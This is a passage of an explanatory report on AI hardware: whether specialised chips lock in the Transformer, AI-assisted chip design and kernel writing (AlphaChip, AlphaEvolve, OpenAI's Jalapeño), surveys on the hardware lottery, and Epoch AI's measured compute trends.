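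Scientific computing offers some support for this. Simulations of weather or molecules often need 64-bit numbers, which language models do not. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the B200 37 trillion and the B300 little more than 1 trillion, so the newer chips are worse for these simulations. Yazdanbakhsh also observes that hardware roadmaps now prioritize AI over scientific computing. But Nvidia has announced a separate Rubin chip for simulations, which Observer says is due in 2028, about two years after the version for AI.

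### Whether specialised chips lock in the Transformer

Yazdanbakhsh worries that chips designed mainly for Transformers could push aside other approaches, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that companies optimise future chips for current workloads.

The main chips remain programmable, so TPU v4 could run language models that its designers had not foreseen, and GPUs can run Mamba and linear attention. Adding hardware support for a new method often takes longer than the usual estimate of one or two generations, though. Researchers showed in 2015 that they could prune most of a network's weights, and Nvidia added support for pruned networks in 2020. IBM researchers trained networks with 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2018, four years before the H100 supported them. Google researchers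 put mixtures of experts into language models in 2017, and Nvidia's 72-GPU racks followed in 2024. These lags are two or three generations of chips if measured from first publication, and shorter if measured from when the method came into wide use.

All of these methods had shown promise on older chips before they got special support, so their success is weak evidence about methods that run too slowly on current chips to attract attention. Programmers can still run any method on a chip's ordinary units, but a method confined to those units falls further behind with each generation. The V100's matrix units were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as its ordinary units were with 32-bit numbers. On the H100, the matrix units are about 30 times as fast if they use 8-bit numbers. Mamba's designers changed their method to use the matrix units within a year, rather than wait for a chip that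 suited it.

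## Reports of AI systems designing chips and writing low-level code

Designers build chips to suit AI workloads, but AI now also shapes chips more directly, since engineers use it to design them and to write the kernels that run on them. If better AI leads to better chips, which in turn lead to better AI, progress could compound. The size of this effect depends on which steps AI speeds up and how long the other steps take.

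### From specification to working chip

After choosing a chip's overall structure, engineers write a circuit description, code that specifies what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* outlines the next steps. Software turns the description into logic gates, and layout tools position the gates and connect them with wires. Engineers check that the chip behaves correctly and that signals arrive on time, then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

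| Stage | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|
| Specification and overall structure | Little evidence, since people still make the main decisions |
| Circuit description | Yes, mainly by improving arithmetic circuits |
| Layout | Probably, but researchers dispute Google's best-known result |
| Checking | Partly, though final checks still use standard tools |
| Manufacture | No evidence |
| Kernels | Yes, sometimes from weeks to days |

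In 2020, the chip-design software company Synopsys released a tool that uses AI to search for better layouts. Language models now also write circuit descriptions and run the design tools. Architect Labs, a start-up, has gone furthest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and the company says AI did nearly everything else in under two weeks. But the design has not been sent for manufacture and runs only on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

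### Google's chip placement and the dispute over its baselines

A chip contains macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, and millions of much smaller cells. The placement of the macros affects wire length, and long wires make a chip slower and less efficient. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A conventional program then placed the small cells in clusters, and the network received a score for the whole layout. Fully evaluating a layout can take hours, and the network needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the score was a quick estimate based on wire length and crowding.

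Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, while the best existing methods took several weeks. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2021, and Google later named the method AlphaChip.

Critics objected that Google had compared its method with weak alternatives. One standard alternative is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, the program also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that Google's method did worse than simulated annealing, human designers and commercial software. One of Markov's two main sources was an early version of a university team's study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng,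 Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the university team had not first trained the network on other chips, a step they consider the method's main advantage. They also objected that the team had used too little computing power, stopped training early and tested outdated kinds of chip. They added that Markov had co-written the other main source without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as upholding their work. According to Data Center Dynamics, Markov responded that Google had still addressed none of the major concerns.

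Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests on more modern chip designs, using more computing power, twice the recommended training and the pre-trained network that Google had released. The table gives their results on the only modern test design that Google has made public.

| Method | Google's score (lower is better) | Estimated wire length (metres) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 hours |
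| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 hours |
| Commercial tool | 0.946 | 0.75 | about 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | not listed |

Google's published run scored 0.787 on this design, so the university team was probably running AlphaChip properly. The commercial tool had the shortest wires despite a poor score, which suggests the score is a weak guide to quality. In nine other tests, simulated annealing had the best score in six and AlphaChip in three, but AlphaChip did better than simulated annealing on timing in more than half of the tests.

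Google's strongest evidence is that its own engineers use AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in the generation after that. In a blind internal test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 layouts to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Nobody outside Google can repeat this test because the designs are secret. AlphaChip may well work better on TPUs, since Google trained it on TPU blocks. Use in a product shows that a layout was good enough, but it doesn't show that an ordinary program would have done worse. The public comparisons favour the critics.

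### AlphaEvolve's kernels and circuits

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to improve programs. People supply a starting program, instructions and an automatic test. The system takes earlier programs from a database, asks a model for changes, and tests the results, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. It keeps only the best correct programs and uses them for the next round. Kernels suit this method because a computer can quickly check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

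Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster by dividing the work differently. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster, and cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

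VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and that the chip's designers confirmed the circuit still worked correctly. This gain is harder to judge because neither report states how much area or power the change saved.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom for inference, not training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 216 gigabytes of main memory, a bandwidth of 15.4 trillion bytes per second and a speed of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. That gives a ridge point of about 870 operations per byte, less than half of Rubin's 1,823, so Jalapeño needs smaller batches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

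On most accelerators, the cores share one memory system and sometimes have to wait for one another. Jalapeño has 64 slices, each with a core and its own 3.4 gigabytes or so of main memory, which the core can read quickly and with a predictable delay. A fast network carries data between cores for the calculations they share, and a slower, general network handles less common traffic, such as reading from another core's memory.

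This design makes programming harder, because software has to decide where to put each part of the model and the KV cache. The chip also has to fetch data before a core needs it, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points out that this requires good predictions. OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to find suitable kernels and fetching patterns.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip's peak output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, checked runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison and estimate that Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin but about the same per dollar. They caution that the test requests were simpler than real work by AI agents. The results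 show that the chip performs well but don't measure how much AI contributed to it.

OpenAI's engineers took nine months to get from starting the circuit description in February 2025 to tape-out that November. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Roach that 18 months to two years had been usual. But Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, so less time was saved if the usual figure includes early planning.

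Factors other than AI also contributed to the speed. Ho credits a very talented team and says it avoided difficult features such as stacking chips. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom often reuses its circuits to speed up custom designs, though Ho says most of Jalapeño's circuit description was new. By August 2026, OpenAI had a revised version in manufacture with about 25% better performance per watt, so the first design left a lot of room for improvement.

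### Savings on blocks of a chip

OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of logic gates by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. Its August estimate for the vector unit was 8%. Some circuits improved more. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI has not published the percentage saving for the whole chip, which must be smaller because the chip also contains memory, networks and other circuits.

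OpenAI compared these circuits with earlier human designs, not with what a second team could have achieved in the same time without AI. The closest thing to such a comparison is a 2025 remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* quotes him as saying that human experts would have needed about another month to find the improvements. If so, AI saved weeks on this task, and the rest of the nine-month reduction must have come from elsewhere. The models OpenAI used at the start, such as o3-mini, were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

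OpenAI has since applied newer models to AMD's chips. It reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area over AMD's heavily optimised designs for blocks of its flagship GPU, but doesn't say how it combines the three measures into one figure. OpenAI describes the improvements as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. AMD's announcement of the partnership (AMD, 2026) gives no figures for circuits. OpenAI is also a major customer of AMD, so neither company is a neutral source.

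OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model had to make an existing design faster, and in the other it had to design the processor from written requirements. A design scored zero if it gave wrong results or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score depended on instructions completed per clock cycle multiplied by estimated cycles per second. Over 9,881 runs, newer models generally did better, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both processors when improving existing designs.

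All five models scored higher when they started from written requirements. OpenAI acknowledges that this may be partly because the models could leave out features of the original processors, such as performance counters and some instructions. It adds that a stricter area limit and timing checks after layout would make the test more realistic. A score of 1 represents the best design seen under the test's rules, not a human expert's work, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with chip designers. It is still good evidence that models are improving at small designs.

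### AI-written kernels in 2026

AI has saved time most clearly on kernels. OpenAI used Codex with GPT-Astra to get three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, although it had not planned to support them. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. But the first chips had arrived only in May, so the experts had had little time to tune their kernels on real hardware. The 32.5% gain on FlashAttention is smaller, but people had already worked on that kernel for years.

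Other groups are building similar tools. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites at least seven other kernel-writing systems from 2025 and 2026, including one from Nvidia.

If AI agents could write kernels with little human effort, the software side of Hooker's hardware lottery would matter less. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's compressed form of attention until it tested a DeepSeek model on Jalapeño, and that Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. If an agent can also write kernels for a capsule network or a new kind of recurrent network, researchers could test it fairly before anyone knows whether it is worth the effort. So far the published examples are mostly Transformer parts, for which an agent can learn from many existing kernels. A good kernel also can't add circuits that a chip lacks.

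### How much compute the loop adds

Companies reported nearly all of these gains for their own products. AlphaChip is the main case in which outsiders could compare the method with good alternatives, and most of its advantage disappeared when they did. Even if the reported gains are real, their effect on the supply of compute may be modest.

Suppose factories produce the same number of wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) each year, and manufacturing takes as long as before. Suppose also that without the new AI tools, compute per wafer would grow by 40% a year, with better design and better manufacturing contributing equally. Better design alone would then increase compute per wafer by about 18% a year, since 1.18 × 1.18 is about 1.4.

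If arithmetic units take up 30% of a chip, making them 10% smaller reduces the chip's area by 3%, so a wafer holds about 3% more chips (1/0.97). If designers instead fill the freed space with more arithmetic units, each chip has about 11% more of them (1/0.9). The extra units help with training and prefill but hardly at all with decode. If designers shrank the units by another 10% in every two-year generation, the gain would be between 1.5% a year (from more chips per wafer) and 5.4% a year (from more units per chip).

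Jalapeño took nine months to design and six to manufacture, and Shan and colleagues expect most of its production at the end of 2027. The whole process takes about 34 months and would have taken 43 with an 18-month design stage, so halving the design time shortens it by only about a fifth. Design improvements raise compute by 18% a year. Because they arrive nine months sooner, the chips made in any given year provide about 13% more compute (1.18^0.75 ≈ 1.13). Later generations also arrive nine months sooner, so this advantage does not grow. Even if design took no time, the advantage would be only 29%.

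The growth rate itself would rise if each design had to wait until the previous chip was in full production. A new generation would then appear every 34 months instead of 43, and compute per wafer would grow by 46% a year instead of 40%. But companies already work on several generations at once, and Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat such fast projects back to back, because the underlying technology won't be ready.

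Making a kernel 20% faster lets the same chips do only 0.8% more work if the kernel takes up 5% of the running time, as in the Gemini example, and 9% more if it takes up half. They do 20% more only if every kernel speeds up by that much. Unlike a new circuit, a new kernel can run on chips already in use, so the gain comes almost immediately. The chip's peak speed still limits such gains.

| Change | Cautious estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
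|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units 10% smaller | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| Design time halved | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Kernels 20% faster | 0.8% | 9% | 20% |
| All three together | 4% | 28% | 51% |

The cautious estimate assumes that a finished design has to wait for factory capacity, which cancels the time saved. The middle estimate of 28% equals about nine months of growth at the assumed rate. These are increases in the compute available in a year, not in the growth rate. Growth would stay faster year after year only if AI kept finding new savings of similar size, and growth models of this loop have to include that assumption explicitly.

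AI help with chip design is also slow to benefit AI development. Models from early 2025 helped design Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI won't have in large numbers until late 2027. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the company will still depend on Nvidia and others for training. Jalapeño can therefore speed up the training of new models only indirectly, by taking over inference work and freeing other chips for training.

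## Surveys of researchers and counts of published papers

If hardware affects which ideas succeed, the effect may show up in which papers do well, which topics researchers choose and how they explain the field's progress. But papers record only work that someone managed to finish, and surveys mostly reach people who stayed in the field.

### GPUs, citations and awards

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked at whether papers that reported more or faster GPUs had more citations and awards. They collected 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

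They first recorded by hand which GPUs each of 400 papers used and how many. Two people worked separately on 120 of these papers and agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases and on the number in 87.5%. The team then tested a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the same task. It scored 0.93 for naming the GPUs and 0.88 for getting both the GPU model and the number right, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false answers. They then used it on the whole collection.

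Only 5,360 papers gave both an identifiable GPU model and the number of GPUs used. For each of these, the team multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak 16-bit speed of one GPU, so eight A100s count as 8 × 312, or 2,496 trillion operations per second. The median rose from 91 trillion in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. Most of this research therefore used far less hardware than DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 2,048 H800s.

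In each year from 2020 to 2023, the papers in the top fifth by GPU speed had 84% to 90% of the total speed, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If GPUs made no difference, these papers would have about 20% of the citations and awards.

Chen and colleagues ranked 2,194 papers from those years by citations, comparing each with papers on the same topic from the same year. They also adjusted for the conference and the numbers of authors and institutions. Papers with ten times the GPU speed ranked 3.5 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), enough to move a paper from the middle of the ranking to just above it. GPU speed explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in rank. With another standard way of ranking citations, the difference shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

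The analysis of awards used 5,357 papers from all six years. A tenfold higher GPU count was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). If a paper with one GPU had a 2% chance of an award, a similar paper with ten would have a chance of about 3.4%. Newer GPUs (the A100's generation or later) had no clear link with awards. A large number of GPUs may partly be a sign of a well-funded group. But an A100 is only 2.5 times as fast as the V100 before it, so the effect of a newer generation would be harder to detect than that of a tenfold increase in number.

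### Why the link with GPUs doesn't show cause

Groups with many GPUs also tend to have well-known members and partners in industry, and either could bring citations. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the earlier records of authors and institutions, the difference in citation rank fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points on a slightly smaller sample. They couldn't measure everything that distinguishes these groups, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. Success may also come before the GPUs, because it attracts funding that can buy them.

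The GPU figures are rough. Eight A100s may have run for an hour or for three months, and only 38% of the 240 papers the team checked gave any indication of how long. A paper that uses a commercial model over the internet may report no GPUs, although the model runs on many.

The sample could even hide a real benefit from GPUs, since it contains only accepted papers. Suppose reviewers accept a paper if it has either a very good idea or very large experiments. The accepted papers that used few GPUs would then have better ideas on average and be cited for that reason, even if more GPUs would have helped every one of them.

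A more basic problem with using the study to test the hardware lottery is that it compares more GPUs with fewer, while Hooker's argument is about whether a method suits GPUs. Ranking papers within their topic also removes part of the effect that Hooker describes. GPU speeds were higher in work on AI agents, code and language modelling than in work on syntax or sentiment. If cheap GPUs drew researchers from syntax to language modelling, the rankings within each topic might not change.

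### The software lottery

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing about how the field had changed over their careers. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each. About 69% of the researchers worked in universities and the rest in industry. The team chose people at different career stages and in different research areas, and asked them to recommend others.

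Several participants described what Gururaja and colleagues call a software lottery, in which researchers who settle on the same software also settle on the methods it makes easy. One participant said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". These accounts are evidence for the software part of Hooker's lottery, not for a separate effect.

Participants remembered writing their own code for each project or using their research group's. One recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Shared frameworks such as PyTorch came next, and later Hugging Face, which distributes trained models that anyone can download and adapt. The time new students needed to get started fell from six months to a few weeks. But work that doesn't fit the shared tools became harder by comparison, because researchers who build everything from scratch have to compete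 with people who don't. Gururaja and colleagues liken a popular tool to hidden funding for the kind of research it supports.

Several mid-career participants strongly disliked the programming language Python, which one called "a complete disaster in terms of memory", but they used it because the good tools were written for it. Researchers also converged on particular models. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited Google's BERT, though not all of them used it.

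The interviews are good evidence that convenience affects what researchers do, and they fit the tests by Mince and colleagues, in which many functions failed on an unfamiliar chip. They are weak evidence that a better method lost. Participants also described other pressures, including reviewers who reject work that departs from the current approach. Some criticised funders for dropping ideas that didn't quickly score well on standard tests, and thought this had held neural networks back until 2011. Hooker blames unsuitable chips for much the same delay.

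The sample leaves out the people most likely to have lost such a lottery. Participants needed at least three publications in the field, and nearly all worked at Western institutions. One participant mentioned colleagues from linguistics who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning, but the team didn't interview anyone who had left.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

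*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI preprints, which are papers that researchers post online. The range grew at first, as people tried deep learning on many kinds of problem, then levelled off and may have begun to shrink. Companies covered a narrower range than universities and public bodies, and more of their work was on language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite US universities that often work with companies also covered a fairly narrow range, so smaller institutions may be helping to keep the field diverse.

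A hardware lottery is one possible explanation for this pattern. Researchers may also have dropped some topics because deep learning had made them less interesting, and companies work on what they can sell. The early growth doesn't fit a simple version of the lottery well, since researchers were adopting GPUs during the same period. The range of topics is also a poor measure of the range of methods, because researchers could apply the same Transformer to 50 problems.

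### How much progress researchers attribute to hardware

The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Katja Grace and others working with the research group AI Impacts, told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years. It then asked them to imagine that the cost had fallen only by a factor of 5, and asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Four similar questions asked about halving researcher effort, work on training data, funding or progress in algorithms.

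The survey went to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each person who reached this part received three of the five questions, chosen at random, so only 59 to 71 people answered each question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions with 738 respondents, each of whom again received only some of them. The table gives the median answers.

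| Imagined change over the past decade | Less progress, 2016 survey | Less progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Hardware again ranked highest, but algorithms dropped to the bottom with researcher effort. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results of a fourth round, from 2024, were still to come.

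Grace and colleagues point out that the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) defends that view with a simple economic model in which Moore's law is the primary driver.

The wording probably favours hardware. If the cost of computing had fallen only 5-fold, it would have been four times as high as it was at the end of the decade, and about twice as high halfway through. The other questions only halve an input. The 2016 questions also included sample answers, which were 75% and 20% for hardware, 50% and 20% for researcher effort, and 20% for the other three. People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just read.

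The answers also add up to too much. If progress were a sum of separate contributions, halving every input would halve it, but the 2022 medians total 220%. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but the gap is very large. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, since Grace and colleagues found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100%. Others may think the inputs depend on one another, so that better algorithms are worth less without the hardware to run them. That would fit the scaling experiments, in which the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute.

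Even with perfect wording, the question is about the price of computing, not which calculations chips do well. Researchers who answer 60% believe cheaper hardware sped up AI progress, which supports the timing claim. But they could give the same answer whether or not they thought different chips would have favoured a different method.

### Ideas that never became papers

Counts of papers leave out the ideas that nobody pursued, which are the ones that matter most for the hardware lottery. If a researcher tries a new kind of network, finds that it runs 20 times too slowly on a GPU and gives up, there is usually no paper to count. If a method has only a few papers, you can't tell from the count whether it is bad or just slow.

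A survey can at least cover abandoned work. In 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked US researchers how often they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, data or researchers. *Resource Democratization* (2024) reports the results, based on 533 full or partial responses. Of the respondents, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, so presumably more than half had. About three-quarters had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. But respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

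Similarly, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Yet 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, a larger share than for any other factor. Both views can be true if a few very large projects accounted for much of the progress. Only 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive progress in the next decade. In a later survey covered by TechSpot, 76% of 475 researchers doubted that more computing power and data for current models would lead to human-level general AI.

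Gelles and colleagues finished their survey before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough, so the answers might well be different now. The survey's categories also fit the hardware lottery badly. Someone who gave up on a method because GPUs ran it slowly could call that a lack of compute, or a lack of programmers if a good kernel would have solved the problem. A researcher who never considered the method, because everyone knew such methods were slow, would have no project to report.

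## Measured trends in chips and computing capacity

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend a few measured growth rates into the future. Most of these rates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Companies publish few of the underlying numbers, so Epoch AI estimates many of them from revenue, prices and specifications. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

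### The factors behind training compute

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × duration

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes about 3.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time of the estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 146 days on the same machines at the same speed.

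Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of these factors, using the largest models released since 2018. The shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Duration | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

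The three rates multiply to 3.6, but total training compute for these models grew 4.2-fold a year. The two figures differ because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. It knew the share of peak speed that chips reached for only 22 models, so the three rates don't include that share, which rose about 1.1-fold a year.

With the same number of chips and the same training time, better chips would have raised training compute by about 41% a year. That figure depends somewhat on the starting date. If the series begins in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows by about 60% a year.

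### Better chips and bigger budgets

Chip sales show how much of the growth in computing capacity came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimated sales and prices for 24 types of chip from 2023 to 2025. It measured performance as peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as higher performance. Its quarterly figures add up to spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars.

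| Change from the year before | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Total performance bought | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Share of growth from performance per dollar | 15% | 57% |

In 2024 companies mostly bought more of the same chips, and in 2025 they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar improved by an average of 49% a year over the three years (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). But it improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, so a forecaster who extended the trend then would have been far too pessimistic.

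The average looks more reliable over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which is also an average gain of 49% a year. But prices reflect business decisions as well as engineering. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, while Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to make. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would jump without any change to its chips.

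The split between more chips and better chips differs in other data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses, reports that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study of the leading AI supercomputers, whose total speed grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year, so better chips accounted for half of the growth. They accounted for about a quarter of the growth for training runs, which also became longer.

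### Speed, memory and links

Peak speed has the longest record. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year across AI chips. Heffernan also cites a 2026 study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, which found that it grew 62% a year on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, doubling every 1.43 years. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly, by about 34% a year.

Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and Rubin allow a comparison of speed, memory and links over the same four years.

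| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0× | 42% |
| Speed in the shortest training format (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 (8 bits) | 35,000 (4 bits) | 17.7× | 105% |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | 3.6× | 38% |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7× | 55% |
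| Links to other GPUs (trillion bytes per second) | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.0× | 41% |

These rates come from two chips made by one company, and another pair would give somewhat different rates. Even so, no single rate describes hardware progress. A program limited by memory bandwidth runs 5.7 times as fast on Rubin as on the H100. One limited by 16-bit arithmetic runs only 4 times as fast, while one that can move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic runs almost 18 times as fast.

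Such differences can change which of two methods is faster, even if neither method improves. Suppose method X is limited by arithmetic speed and works equally well with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, while method Y is limited by memory bandwidth. If X takes ten days on a set of H100s and Y takes five, then on the same number of Rubins X takes 0.57 days and Y takes 0.87.

The balance point between arithmetic and memory can also move within a generation. Epoch AI lists two Blackwell racks, the GB200 and the newer GB300, each with 72 GPUs. From the first to the second, 4-bit speed rose from 720 to 1,080 quadrillion operations per second and memory rose from 13.4 to 20.7 trillion bytes, but bandwidth stayed at 576 trillion bytes per second. The balance point therefore rose from 1,250 to 1,875 operations per byte. Prefill can run up to 50% faster on the GB300, but reading the weights during decode takes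 as long as before, although the extra memory has room for more conversations. Rubin's balance point is slightly lower, at 1,823, so arithmetic speed doesn't always grow faster than bandwidth.

### How much came from shorter numbers

Nvidia's top training speed rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin. On a logarithmic scale, number formats with fewer bits account for 38% of that rise, and for about half of the rise from the H100 to Rubin.

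Whether a published trend includes this gain depends on how it measures speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, so it excludes the gain. By Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, Rubin is about 9 times as powerful as the H100 instead of 18 times. Rubin still scores well on this measure because Nvidia increased its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds much more than its 16-bit speed.

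This source of speed will run out. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice before they reach a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, the remaining gain is a factor of 4, which would take less than four years at the pace of the last four years. Accuracy will probably set a limit sooner, since a 2-bit number can take only four values. New formats also spread slowly, and Epoch AI found that past ones took three to four years to come into wide use.

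### Three estimates from 2026

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which the company had not yet recorded any sales by July.

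An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from January, put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That estimate included the rush of 2023 and counted all available chips instead of each quarter's sales. The sales figures are uncertain. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's range for the H100 and H200 is about 467,000 to 647,000 chips. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take those ranges too literally.

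AI agents work through long tasks by themselves, so they need a lot of memory for earlier text. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from November, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, counting all chips sold to date, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, explains how Epoch AI estimated chips' capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI assumed that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, then calculated how many requests a chip could serve at once. That number depends on memory capacity, bandwidth, links and number formats as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, one GB300 can do as much as eight H200s, and Blackwell chips made up 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of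 its peak speed.

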